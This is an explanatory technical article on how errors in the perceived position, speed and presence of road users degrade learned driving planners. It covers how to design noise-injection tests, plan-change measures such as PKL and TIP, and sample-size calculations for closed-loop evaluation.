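# How Errors in Perceived Distance, Speed and Presence of Road Users Affect Learned Driving Planners

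## What does a driving planner take from perception, and how can that be wrong?

An automated car repeats the same cycle several times a second. Cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the street. Perception software turns the recordings into a description of where road users are and how fast they are moving. A planner then uses the description to choose a path and a speed for the next few seconds. The planner has no other information about the street, so if the description places a cyclist two metres too far away, or leaves her out, the planner chooses a path and speed as if that were correct.

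Engineers still write some planners as explicit rules, but many planners are now neural networks that learned to drive from data. Nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will respond to a wrong description, so researchers corrupt the description on purpose and measure how much worse the car drives.

### From sensor to plan

For example, on a city street, the ego vehicle (the car the planner drives) follows a delivery van at 10 m/s. A cyclist rides ahead on the right, and a pedestrian stands half hidden behind a parked car. Other road users in the scene, here the van, the cyclist and the pedestrian, are usually called actors.

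Perception begins with a detector, a neural network that places a three-dimensional box around each actor and attaches a class, such as "cyclist", and a confidence. *Bridging Perspectives* (Käppeler, Çiçek and colleagues, 2025) presents a camera-only system that describes each box with eleven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its size, two for its heading (a sine and a cosine) and three for its velocity. Tracking links the boxes over time. The system moves each box from the previous frame along its last estimated velocity, corrects for the ego vehicle's motion, and starts searching for the actor there. If the new frame yields a confident detection, the actor keeps its identity number. A wrong velocity therefore affects both the planner, which takes it as input, and perception, which uses it to find the actor again.

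*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner of a common type. It reads the boxes as seen from above, a map of the road layout, the ego vehicle's current speed and a command such as "turn left". It outputs a trajectory for the next three seconds, made up of waypoints that each have a position and a heading. A controller converts the waypoints into steering and acceleration. Only the early part of the trajectory has much effect. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) points out that in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, the controller uses only the first two seconds of a trajectory. The planner produces a new trajectory well before those two seconds are over.

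Some systems don't give the planner a list of boxes. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares both designs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. PlanT 2.0 receives the state of each object as data. TF++ is an end-to-end model that takes in camera images and lidar points and outputs a path and a target speed. Between input and output it has only internal features, which are large arrays of numbers whose meaning emerged in training.

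An experimenter can place the cyclist two metres further away for PlanT 2.0 by changing her coordinates. TF++ has no such coordinates, so the experimenter would have to alter the images and lidar points to make her appear further off, or disturb the features without knowing what error in metres that amounts to. Hanselmann and colleagues corrupt boxes and leave errors in internal features to future work. InterFuser, another system in the CARLA comparison, is a mixed case. It predicts waypoints from cameras and lidar, but it also predicts a map of object density, which goes to an explicit safety module. Noise added to that map would affect the safety module but not the network that proposed the waypoints.

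### What can be wrong with the list

A *distance error* is the difference between an actor's true and reported positions. For example, the van may be 25 m ahead but listed at 27 m. Camera systems tend to err along the line of sight, because an object's depth is harder to determine from an image than its direction. Much smaller errors can matter across the line of sight, where half a metre may shift the cyclist's reported position out of the ego vehicle's lane.

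A *speed error* is the difference between an actor's true and reported velocity. For example, the van has braked from 8 to 5 m/s, but the list still has it at 8. This differs from an error in the ego vehicle's speed, which normally comes from the car's own instruments and reaches the planner as a separate input. The distinction matters because some planners, including some end-to-end models, rely heavily on ego speed.

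A *missed detection* is an actor that is present but absent from the planner's input, for one frame or longer. The pedestrian behind the parked car could easily be missed. A *false positive* is a reported actor that does not exist. It is often a second copy of a real actor. Hanselmann and colleagues describe duplicate boxes at several depths along the same viewing ray as characteristic of camera detectors. The van then appears at both 25 m and 20 m, and the car may brake for the copy. Real errors also cluster in time and between neighbouring actors.

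With a rule-based planner one can calculate what such an error does. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following the car in front that is more than twenty years old, sets the acceleration as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *a* its acceleration limit, *δ* a fixed exponent, *s* the gap to the car in front and *s*\* the safety margin. Suppose that margin and gap are both 20 m. The last term is then 1, and the car slows. If perception reports the gap as 25 m, the term falls to 0.64, and a car well below its target speed accelerates towards the vehicle in front. A learned planner comes with no such formula, and the effect has to be measured.

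### Why most benchmarks leave these errors out

Most research on learned planners has not measured how perception errors affect them. Hanselmann and colleagues observe that such work typically gives the planner the true state of the world, called ground-truth input. Dauner and colleagues write that the nuPlan simulation does not model localisation errors, map imperfections or misdetections. Atasever and colleagues group Waymax, another simulator, with nuPlan in this respect.

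The nuPlan labels are not perfect, because no human labelled the 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain that a large offline perception system produced the labels. The system had no time limit and could use later frames to work out what was there in earlier ones, which a moving car cannot do. The team excluded night driving and heavy rain because both would have lowered the quality of the labels. They describe the remaining error as "very limited perception noise".

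Testing planners on clean input is useful because errors in the plan then come from the planner, and two research groups can compare planners without first agreeing on a detector. But a high score on clean input does not show how the same planner behaves when the van is reported two metres out of place.

### How planners learn, and how benchmarks score them

Imitation learning trains a planner to copy recorded or expert driving. Hanselmann and colleagues trained their planner this way, by reducing the absolute difference between its waypoints and the expert's. PlanT 2.0 also learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in simulation and receives a reward based on the result. CaRL, a planner in the CARLA comparison, earned its reward for completing the route, and violations either cut the reward or ended the attempt. Imitation learning covers only the situations that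 the expert got into, whereas reinforcement learning also includes the consequences of the planner's own mistakes. Neither method exposes a planner to perception errors if the training input is clean.

Tests also come in two forms. In open loop, the simulator replays a recording and compares each plan with what the human driver did, without carrying out the plan. In closed loop, the plan moves the simulated car, and the next input depends on where the car ended up. The other actors either replay their recorded motion ("non-reactive") or respond to the ego vehicle ("reactive"; in nuPlan the vehicles then follow IDM). The choice of test matters greatly when studying perception errors, because a wrong distance in open loop affects only the plan for that frame, while in closed loop it can push the car off course, or the planner can recover when it receives a correct distance a moment later.

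The open-loop measures are mostly distances. *Average displacement error* is the average distance between the planned and human trajectories, and *final displacement error* is the distance between them at the last waypoint. *Collision rate* is the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle hits something. Hanselmann and colleagues compute it in open loop by checking whether the planned trajectory would hit another object within three seconds. In closed loop, it is based on collisions the simulated car actually has.

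Closed-loop benchmarks usually fold several measures into one composite score. For a single nuPlan scenario the score is a product of penalties multiplied by a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers *m* cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. Each equals 1 if there is no failure and 0 if there is a serious one; those for collisions and wrong direction can also equal 0.5. The weighted part consists of time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that fails the time-to-collision test near the cyclist but otherwise drives perfectly scores 11/16, about 0.69, while one that hits her scores 0. CARLA's driving score similarly multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty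 for infractions.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank the same planners in opposite orders. In tests by Dauner and colleagues, IDM scored 38 out of 100 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop, while PDM-Open, a small network of their own, scored 86 and 50 to 54. Karnchanachari and colleagues used other scenarios and a scale from 0 to 1, and found the same reversal between IDM (0.30 open, 0.73 and 0.76 closed) and the learned planner UrbanDriver (0.90 open, 0.68 and 0.67 closed). They caution that reactive traffic also follows IDM, which may favour IDM as a planner, though IDM also led when the traffic replayed its recording.

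The reason is that the two tests reward different things. IDM may choose a different lane from the human driver and stay safely in it, which loses it nearly all of its open-loop score but none of its closed-loop score. A learned planner predicts the human's path closely, but once it drives, its small errors accumulate and carry it into situations that its training data lacked. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score in the comparison, although its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the ego vehicle's own motion. It receives no information about other actors, so errors in perceiving them could not have lowered that score.

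### How large real errors are

Most published error sizes come from nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore with labels for ten classes of object. Its *average precision* score summarises how reliably a detector finds objects. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a reported box counts as a find if it has the right class and its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground plane. The thresholds for average precision are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. nuScenes计算 position and velocity errors only from matches within 2 m, so the position error cannot exceed 2 m, but the velocity error has no such limit. At this 2 m threshold, a van reported 3 m out of place counts as one miss and one false positive and does not raise the average position error.

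*BEVDilation* (2025), a detector that combines lidar with cameras and takes its box measurements from the lidar, has an average position error of 0.248 m and a velocity error of 0.178 m/s on the nuScenes test set. The camera-only system by Käppeler and colleagues reaches 0.360 m and 0.168 m/s. Its position error is about 45% larger, but its velocity error is no worse, at least for the objects it finds. As a tracker, it has a recall of 0.741, so it fails to track about a quarter of the annotated objects.

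City streets with labels out to about 50 m are a mild setting for perception. *EviScope* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks, whose evaluation includes cars up to 150 m away. With similar sensors, position errors are roughly twice as large as in the city setting, and velocity errors are more than four times as large.

| Detector | Sensors | Dataset | Position error | Velocity error |
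|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BEVDilation* | lidar and cameras | nuScenes | 0.248 m | 0.178 m/s |
| DualViewDistill (Käppeler and colleagues) | cameras | nuScenes | 0.360 m | 0.168 m/s |
| CenterPoint (in Lyu and colleagues) | lidar | TruckScenes | 0.461 m | 3.028 m/s |
| Baseline of Lyu and colleagues | cameras and radar | TruckScenes | 0.655 m | 0.747 m/s |
| Far3D (in Lyu and colleagues) | cameras | TruckScenes | 0.883 m | 1.352 m/s |

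On the truck data, the lidar detector has the smallest position error and by far the largest velocity error. Radar measures speed towards or away from the sensor directly, while lidar and camera detectors have to estimate it from successive frames. This probably explains part of the pattern, but the detectors also differ in many ways besides their sensors. Within a single design, using more frames reduces velocity error. When Lyu and colleagues cut their camera-radar baseline from eight frames to two, its velocity error rose from 0.754 to 0.957 m/s, though the two-frame figure comes from a single training run.

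Error grows with distance, most clearly in raw depth. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) reports that a radar-camera depth method on nuScenes has an average error of 0.86 m at 10 to 20 m and 5.54 m at 50 to 60 m, with far points placed too near. Those figures are for single pixels, and a detector that pools many pixels into one box can do better. For whole boxes, error grows with distance mainly because detectors miss more objects. On Argoverse 2, another dataset of recorded driving, the average precision of Käppeler and colleagues' system is 0.406 within 50 m and 0.264 within 150 m, while its position error rises only from 0.642 to 0.734 m. Sparse4Dv3, which they also tested, lost as much average precision with no rise in position error. Position error is averaged only over the objects a detector finds, so it leaves out the distant objects it misses.

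Occlusion can make a detector miss pedestrians even at short range. In tests on KITTI, an older dataset of street scenes, *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a detector that misses 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones. The occluded pedestrians in that test were 16.9 m away on average, a distance a car at 10 m/s covers in 1.7 seconds.

These averages apply only to traffic like that in the training data. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) ran nuScenes-trained detectors on scenes in which an emergency vehicle cuts through stop-and-go queues. Position error stayed at 0.55 to 0.57 m, but velocity error exceeded 3.1 m/s for every detector, and a check found no mistakes in units or axes. When a planner forecasts motion, a velocity error causes a position error that grows with time. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner by Dauner and colleagues, forecasts each actor at constant velocity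 for eight seconds, so an error of 0.17 m/s moves the final forecast position by about 1.4 m, and an error of 3.1 m/s moves it by about 25 m.

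## How is a noise-injection test built and scored?

A noise-injection test keeps two versions of the same street. The simulator holds the true version, moves the actors in it and registers collisions. The planner receives a copy to which the tester has added errors. If $W$ is the true state of the world, the planner gets

$$\tilde{W} = W + \mathcal{E}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the perception error. *CoPEM* (2022) uses this notation and gives the reason why the method is cheap: a simulator already holds the position of every object, so the tester can shift an object or strike it from the list without generating camera images or lidar points. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, replaced the planner's input in the same way, because realistic sensor simulation is expensive and its output still differs from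 real recordings.

### The procedure

1. Run the planner on ground-truth input in a fixed set of scenarios and record the outcome of every one.
2. Pick one error type, such as distance error, and one size. At each planning step, copy the true list of actors, corrupt the copy and give the planner only the copy.
3. Let the simulator carry out the plan among the true actors, and compute every score from their true positions.
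4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in the same scenarios with larger errors. Plot driving score or collision rate against error size to get the degradation curve.
5. Go through the other error types one at a time, then combine several at sizes that a real detector might produce.
6. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, since a single draw may happen to spare or delete the one actor that matters.

The planner's weights stay fixed throughout. *CoPark* (2026) follows most of this procedure with a parking planner trained on clean observations in simulation. The test adds three levels of Gaussian noise to the position and heading of the boxes of all other cars. It uses five seeds and a clean run as the reference. The success rate fell by 1.2, 3.5 and 9.1 percentage points at the three levels, and collisions between vehicles rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. Because position and heading noise increased together,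 the test cannot determine which caused the extra collisions.

A planner's score on the clean run in step 1 limits how much degradation a test can detect. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) fed the output of real detectors to two planners in closed loop, with ground-truth objects as the reference. On the reference input, the rule-based PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of the events and the learned Diffusion Planner in 56.8%. An event that fails on clean input cannot get much worse, so a planner with many such failures can have a flat degradation curve for that reason alone. The reference in that study contained only objects inside the cameras' views, which is sensible because the comparison would otherwise count actors that no camera could see as detector errors.

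Step 3 matters most when the tester deletes actors. The ego vehicle can still hit the van if it is deleted only from the planner's input, but deleting it from the simulator as well just leaves an emptier street. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) deliberately removed a random share of the vehicles from both in 10,000 scenes, to test whether an imitation-learned model depended on their presence for no good reason. The model drove worse on the emptier streets, although they should have been easier. This result concerns what the model learned from traffic and doesn't show what happens when perception misses a car.

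Some testers add noise to a detector's output instead of to the ground truth. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied depth noise, missed detections and false positives separately to detected traffic lights and signs. The result with no added noise already includes the effect of the detector's own mistakes, so the test measures only the harm from additional ones.

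Step 5 is necessary because the effects of separate errors do not always add up to their combined effect. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and the van is 20 m ahead at 5 m/s, they will collide in 4 seconds unless one changes speed. Reporting the van at 25 m raises the estimate to 5 seconds, and reporting its speed as 8 m/s raises it to 10 seconds. Both errors together raise it to 12.5 seconds, an increase of 8.5 seconds, whereas the separate increases add up to 7 seconds.

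### How large an error, and in which direction?

The simplest method draws a random error of the same typical size for every actor. However, a camera's depth errors grow with distance, so an error proportional to distance is often a better match. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026) multiplies each selected vehicle's distance by a random factor with mean 1 and a standard deviation of *P* percent. At *P* = 10, the typical error is 2.5 m for a van at 25 m and 5 m for one at 50 m. The study tested a search engine for driving videos, so its scores aren't evidence about planners, but the method also works for a planner's input.

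The tester also chooses how large the error is in each direction. *CoPark* draws errors of equal typical size along both axes of the ego vehicle's coordinate frame. To imitate a camera, the tester would instead draw a large error along the line of sight and a smaller one across it, because an error of half a degree in viewing angle shifts an actor at 40 m sideways by only 0.35 m.

The direction of the error also matters. *PEM* (2023) distinguishes boxes that are closer than the actual vehicle, farther away, or off to the side. A van that seems too far away can make the ego vehicle brake late, whereas one that seems too close mostly makes the ride slower and less comfortable. Zero-mean noise mixes the two errors. Testing "2 m too far" and "2 m too near" as separate conditions takes twice as many runs but shows which error harms the planner's driving.

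The size of published noise is easy to misread. In their simplest recipe, Wong and colleagues perturb each component of a box with noise written as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$. By the usual convention, the second number is the variance, so each position coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.32 m. If 0.1 is instead the standard deviation, the noise is about a third as large.

To compare injected noise with a detector's published error, the tester also has to convert between two measures. Benchmarks report the average straight-line distance between true and reported centres. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ along each of two axes, that average is $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25$\sigma$. To match the 0.36 m of the camera system by Käppeler and colleagues, the tester would set $\sigma$ to about 0.29 m. This matches only the average error, and that average excludes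 errors beyond 2 m.

### Fresh noise, lasting bias and missing actors

If the tester draws a new error in every frame, the van jitters around its true position. A planner that reads several frames can average out much of this jitter, and in closed loop a bad plan lasts only until the next frame. If the tester instead draws one error per track, the van appears 2 m too far away for as long as it is in view, and averaging over frames doesn't remove the error.

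Real errors lie somewhere in between, and noise with a memory can imitate them. *Shift & Drift* (2026) uses such noise on the steering and acceleration commands of planners in nuPlan. Each error resembles the previous one, and the resemblance fades with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. The same formula works for an actor's position:

$$e_{k+1} = \rho\, e_k + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma\, z_k, \qquad \rho = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

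Here $z_k$ is a fresh standard Gaussian draw, $\Delta t$ is the time between frames and $\tau$ is the time constant. A tester can change $\tau$ to vary how long errors last without changing their typical size, $\sigma$.

When a test deletes detections, the share of frames affected is hard to interpret without the length of the gaps. In a five-second scenario at ten frames per second, deleting the pedestrian from a fifth of the frames can mean ten scattered frames or one continuous second, in which a car at 10 m/s covers 10 m. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* includes both versions. In the car-following tests of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate helped only up to about 75%, while the length of the gaps had a much stronger effect on whether the car avoided a collision.

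The deletion rate should also depend on the class of actor. The detector that Wong and colleagues imitated found 94% of vehicles, 78% of pedestrians and 62% of cyclists. A uniform deletion rate of 10% would remove too many vehicles and far too few cyclists.

Another weakness of random deletion is that most actors in a busy street have no effect on the plan. If one actor in a scene matters and the tester deletes 5% at random, 95 of every 100 runs leave the important one in place. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) avoided this by deleting five vehicles per scene, selected by distance or speed. Its planner's output changed more when the missing vehicles were close or fast. A tester needs to report which method was used, because random deletion estimates the average harm of a given miss rate, while selective deletion estimates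 the harm of missing an actor that matters.

False positives can likewise have no effect on the planner. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, scattered ghost vehicles over an area of 70 by 30 m around the car. A lane 3 m wide running 35 m ahead covers 5% of that area, so if the ghosts are spread evenly, most land where they are harmless. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* creates ghosts that last one to five frames by copying the boxes of real objects with small changes, which at least puts the ghosts where road users tend to be.

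In all these recipes, the tester chooses the sizes and rates of the errors. The tester can instead draw errors from a model that has learned a particular detector's mistakes, as Wong and colleagues also did, or search for the plausible error that does the most harm, as Hanselmann and colleagues did.

### How a position error becomes a speed error

Many planners read an actor's recent positions as well as its current one, and can work out its speed from them. Fresh position noise then creates a speed error that the tester may not have intended. Suppose two reported positions, taken $\Delta t$ apart, carry independent errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The speed that follows from them is

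$$\hat{v} = \frac{(x_2+e_2)-(x_1+e_1)}{\Delta t} = v + \frac{e_2-e_1}{\Delta t}$$

The variance of the difference between two independent errors is the sum of their variances, $2\sigma^2$. The standard deviation of the speed error is therefore

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}$$

Position noise of 0.3 m, drawn independently at each time step, produces a speed error of about 0.85 m/s when speed is calculated from positions 0.5 seconds apart. The camera system by Käppeler and colleagues had a similar position error but a velocity error of only 0.168 m/s. A tester who matched that system's position error with independent noise would therefore exaggerate its speed error about fivefold, and might then blame the distance error for the resulting collisions. Shorter intervals increase the speed error further, to 4.2 m/s at 0.1 seconds.

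The formula applies to a planner that uses only two positions. Philion and colleagues' planner receives boxes from five frames, half a second apart, and no velocities. Fitting a straight line to all five positions would reduce the speed error from 0.85 to about 0.19 m/s. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network combines the frames, so its effective speed error could fall inside or outside this range.

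If successive errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the speed noise becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\Delta t$. For $\sigma$ = 0.3 m and $\Delta t$ = 0.5 s, it falls from 0.85 m/s with independent errors to 0.67 m/s with a time constant of 0.5 seconds and 0.26 m/s with a time constant of 5 seconds. A constant bias produces no speed noise. Independent noise and lasting bias with the same $\sigma$ therefore test different things, although both appear as "0.3 m" on the horizontal axis of a degradation curve.

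For the same reason, the consistent way to add noise to the planner's history is to corrupt each frame once, save it and build the history from the saved frames. If the tester corrupts only the current frame, the van appears to jump, and the error in its last apparent speed is $\sigma/\Delta t$, or 0.6 m/s in the example. If the tester redraws the noise for the whole history at every step, the van's position half a second ago keeps changing, which doesn't happen in a car that stores its past detections.

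Inputs that depend on one another have to change together. The planner in *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes time to collision, headway and the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car in front, among other variables. Adding independent noise to each can produce a physically impossible scene, such as one where the gap shrinks but the time to collision grows at the same closing speed. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026), a study of lane-change prediction, avoids this by recomputing time to collision from the noisy gaps and speeds. Positions and velocities also have to stay consistent when a planner receives both. The tester can derive the velocities from the noisy positions, or run a tracker on the noisy boxes as a real car would.

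### Measuring the change in the plan

Once the noise is in place, the quickest measurement is to run the planner on the true and corrupted versions of one frame and compare the plans. Philion and colleagues introduced the *planning KL-divergence* (PKL) for this. Their planner divides the area around the car into squares of 0.3 m and estimates how likely the car is to be in each square at a series of moments over roughly the next four seconds. PKL adds up the difference between the two sets of estimates:

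$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t}\sum_{x} p_t(x)\,\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the probability of square $x$ at moment $t$ on true input and $q_t(x)$ the probability on corrupted input. Identical plans give zero. Take a single moment with two squares, one for driving on and one for stopping. If noise changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, PKL is 0.37. If it reverses them to 0.1 and 0.9, PKL is 1.76.

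Philion and colleagues removed one actor's box at a time from a scene and coloured each actor by how much its removal affected the plan. They also placed a false 1 m by 1 m object at each point of a grid, and most of the harmful positions lay on the car's likely path.

PKL requires a planner that outputs probabilities. For a planner that returns a single trajectory, *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) relates PKL to the distance between the two planned trajectories, which is easier to compute and has a unit. Planners that sample their plans at random also need a baseline, or noise floor, because two runs on the same clean input will differ. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which probes planners with hypothetical objects, reports a noise floor for its agreement scores.

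The average PKL of a test depends on the scenes in it. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) grouped a lidar detector's results by the ego vehicle's speed. PKL was 0.13 when the car stood still and 1.35 when it moved at up to 2 m/s, although the detector's average precision was nearly the same (0.49 and 0.51). A test set with many stops at red lights would therefore give almost any detector a low average PKL. The paper also notes that the planner behind PKL has no route to follow, so at a junction it may not know whether to turn left or right.

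The more basic limitation of measuring plan change is that a changed plan is not necessarily worse. Li and Yang describe a car that makes a wide detour because perception has put a cone in the wrong place. The plan changes a great deal, but the detour does little harm. In another case, a slight swerve takes the car into the real cone. Scoring errors by plan change would rank the harmless error as more serious.

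### Measuring the change in the planner's own valuation

Li and Yang therefore look at how the planner values its options. Their method, TIP, named after the paper's title, applies to planners that assign a utility to every candidate action in every possible state of the world and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The best action's lead over an alternative is the difference between their expected utilities. A perception error may shrink that lead, reverse it or leave it unchanged.

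In the main example, a car 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road 6 m wide. Positions across the road run from −3 to 3 m, and the car's path covers −1 to 1 m. A cone stands somewhere between −3 and −2 m, at least 1 m from the path, but perception places it between −1 and 0 m, in the path. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in the path and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is.

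With the true input, driving on has an expected utility of 0, which is 5 higher than braking. The wrong input lowers this to −10, which is 5 lower than braking, so the car brakes unnecessarily. The error has shifted the preference for driving on over braking by −10, from 5 to −5.

Only part of the error contributes to this shift. Let $d(x)$ be the utility of driving on minus that of braking when the cone is at $x$: −5 inside the path and +5 outside it. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the perceived probability density of the cone's position minus the true one: +1 between −1 and 0, −1 between −3 and −2, and zero elsewhere. The change in preference is the integral of their product:

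$$\int_{-3}^{3}\Delta(x)\,d(x)\,dx = (1)(-5)+(-1)(5) = -10$$

This integral works like the inner product of two vectors, so $\Delta$ splits into a component parallel to $d$ and a component perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component contributes nothing to the integral. Li and Yang call the parallel component the *planning-critical error* and the perpendicular one the *planning-invariant error*. The critical share of the squared error is

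$$\frac{\left(\int \Delta\, d\,dx\right)^2}{\int \Delta^2 dx\,\int d^2 dx} = \frac{100}{2\times 150} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Two thirds of the error therefore does not affect the choice between driving on and braking. In the same set-up, a perception error could shift the cone 5 m, from one side of the road to the other, without changing the preference, but a 20 cm shift from just outside the path to just inside it would reverse the decision. The effect of an error is hard to judge from its size in metres without knowing where the planner's decision changes.

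An error can even favour the right choice. In a second example, the cone may be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, and braking is the correct choice, with a lead of 1.67. When perception wrongly narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, braking's lead rises to 5.

To compute the TIP score, Li and Yang run the planner on both inputs and pool the candidate actions. For each candidate, they estimate how much of its lead over that candidate the originally best action has lost. The score is the largest loss. A score of zero means the original action hasn't lost any of its lead over any candidate. The score can be negative even if the plan doesn't change, because an error may remove most of the lead without reversing it.

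The sweep covered six types of noise: false positives, missed detections, and errors in location, heading, velocity and size. Each was applied at several levels to 1,000 five-second scenarios from road tests, with 30 to 500 objects per scene. TIP, PKL and two conventional detector scores all worsened as each type of noise grew. One of the conventional scores, the nuScenes detection score, stopped changing when velocity noise was high, because its formula counts every average velocity error above 1 m/s as the worst possible. The other, which accepts a match only within 0.2 m, changed unevenly once velocity noise exceeded 1 m/s. TIP and PKL kept changing over the whole range.

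The sweep is good evidence that the two planner-based measures detect these errors. But no car carried out the altered plans, so the sweep cannot show driving outcomes, such as how many collisions a given speed error causes.

TIP and PKL often disagree on individual scenes. In one scene, false vehicles on both sides of the car barely changed its path, so PKL was close to zero, but TIP gave a large loss because that path now ran dangerously close to two perceived obstacles. When the car stays still whatever the input, PKL can instead be large because of probability shifts among very unlikely positions, which TIP mostly ignores. Li and Yang also show that the most harmful missed obstacle need not be the nearest one, which PKL did not reflect.

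Both teams asked people which error looked more dangerous. Philion and colleagues collected 730 answers on 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, and 79% of the answers agreed with PKL. Li and Yang had ten drivers compare pairs of scenes, and the drivers sided with TIP over PKL in 61% of cases. Some comments in the first survey suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

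PKL and TIP were built to grade detectors with one fixed planner, so they can show which errors affect a given planner most but not which of two planners copes better with errors. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only within the same planner. A planner that spreads its probabilities widely may have a lower PKL than a more decisive one without driving any better.

### Measuring the drive

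*PEM* calls a perception error critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour. By that standard, the final measure has to be how the car drives in closed loop, scored against the true actors. Collision rate and driving score mean the same thing for every planner, so they can be used to compare planners in ways that PKL and TIP cannot. They also account for recovery, such as when a car brakes late for a van but still stops in time.

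Collision counts reveal little per run because collisions are rare and each run yields only a yes or a no. Continuous measures provide more information. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* recorded the smallest distance to other vehicles, in metres and in seconds. If noise cuts the usual closest approach from 3 m to 1 m, a few dozen runs may reveal the change long before the collision rate moves. It makes sense to use plan changes or TIP first to find the errors and scenes that matter, then test those in the more resource-intensive closed-loop runs.

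### How many scenarios does a test need?

Suppose a planner collides in 3.4% of scenarios on clean input and 5.9% with noise. In 100 scenarios this would be about three collisions against six, which could easily be chance. The usual requirement is 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five, at a significance level of 5%. If the clean and noisy runs use different scenarios, the number needed per condition is approximately

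$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.034$ and $p_2 = 0.059$, this gives about 1,100 scenarios per condition, or 2,200 runs. Published tests are often smaller. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) used 500 scenarios for each level of lidar noise. With 500 unpaired runs per condition, a clean collision rate of 3.4% would have to rise to about 7.4% for the test to detect the increase with the same reliability.

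Pairing reduces the number. The tester runs every scenario twice, once clean and once with noise, with the same starting positions and traffic. Some scenarios end in a collision both times because they are hard, and many never do. Neither group reveals anything about the noise, and in an unpaired test the chance mix of hard and easy scenarios only blurs the comparison. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the scenarios whose outcome changed. If $\psi$ is their share and $\delta$ the difference between the two collision rates, the number of scenarios needed is approximately

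$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The saving depends on how often noise happens to prevent a collision as well as cause one:

| Design, for 3.4% against 5.9% | Scenarios whose outcome changes | Scenarios needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | – | 1,100 per condition | 2,200 |
| Paired, noise only causes collisions | 2.5% | 310 | 620 |
| Paired, noise causes 3.75% and prevents 1.25% | 5% | 630 | 1,260 |
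| Paired, the two outcomes are unrelated | 8.9% | 1,100 | 2,200 |

Pairing runs can make a small difference detectable. *PA-SaR* (2026), a study of search-and-rescue robots, compared two levels of measurement noise on 250 matched runs and found more collisions at the higher level (p = 0.0039). Nine runs that changed outcome, all for the worse, would give that p-value. The robots completed slightly more missions at the lowest noise level than without noise, but the study rightly does not treat this as a benefit of worse sensing.

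The tester can also pair the noise across levels by drawing one set of random numbers and scaling it for each level. The van's error then has the same direction at the 0.5 m and 1 m noise levels. For missed detections, each actor gets a random number between 0 and 1 per frame, or per track if misses should persist across frames, and disappears when that number is below the deletion rate. Every actor missing at 5% is then also missing at 10%, which removes some of the random variation from the degradation curve. In closed loop, the runs still diverge once the plans differ.

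More noise draws per scenario do not replace more scenarios, because runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. Five draws in each of 100 scenarios make 500 runs, but if the correlation between outcomes within a scenario is 0.5, those runs carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. Making many comparisons can also produce false positives. Six error types at five sizes make 30 tests against the clean run, and at a 5% significance level one or two would be expected to look significant even if the noise had no effect. A steady rise along the degradation curve is therefore more convincing than one significant point on it.

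## How much do wrong distances and speeds worsen driving?

Some of the harm from wrong distances and speeds follows from the physics of braking and applies to any planner. How often these errors cause collisions depends on how much margin for error the planner leaves, and only experiments can measure that effect.
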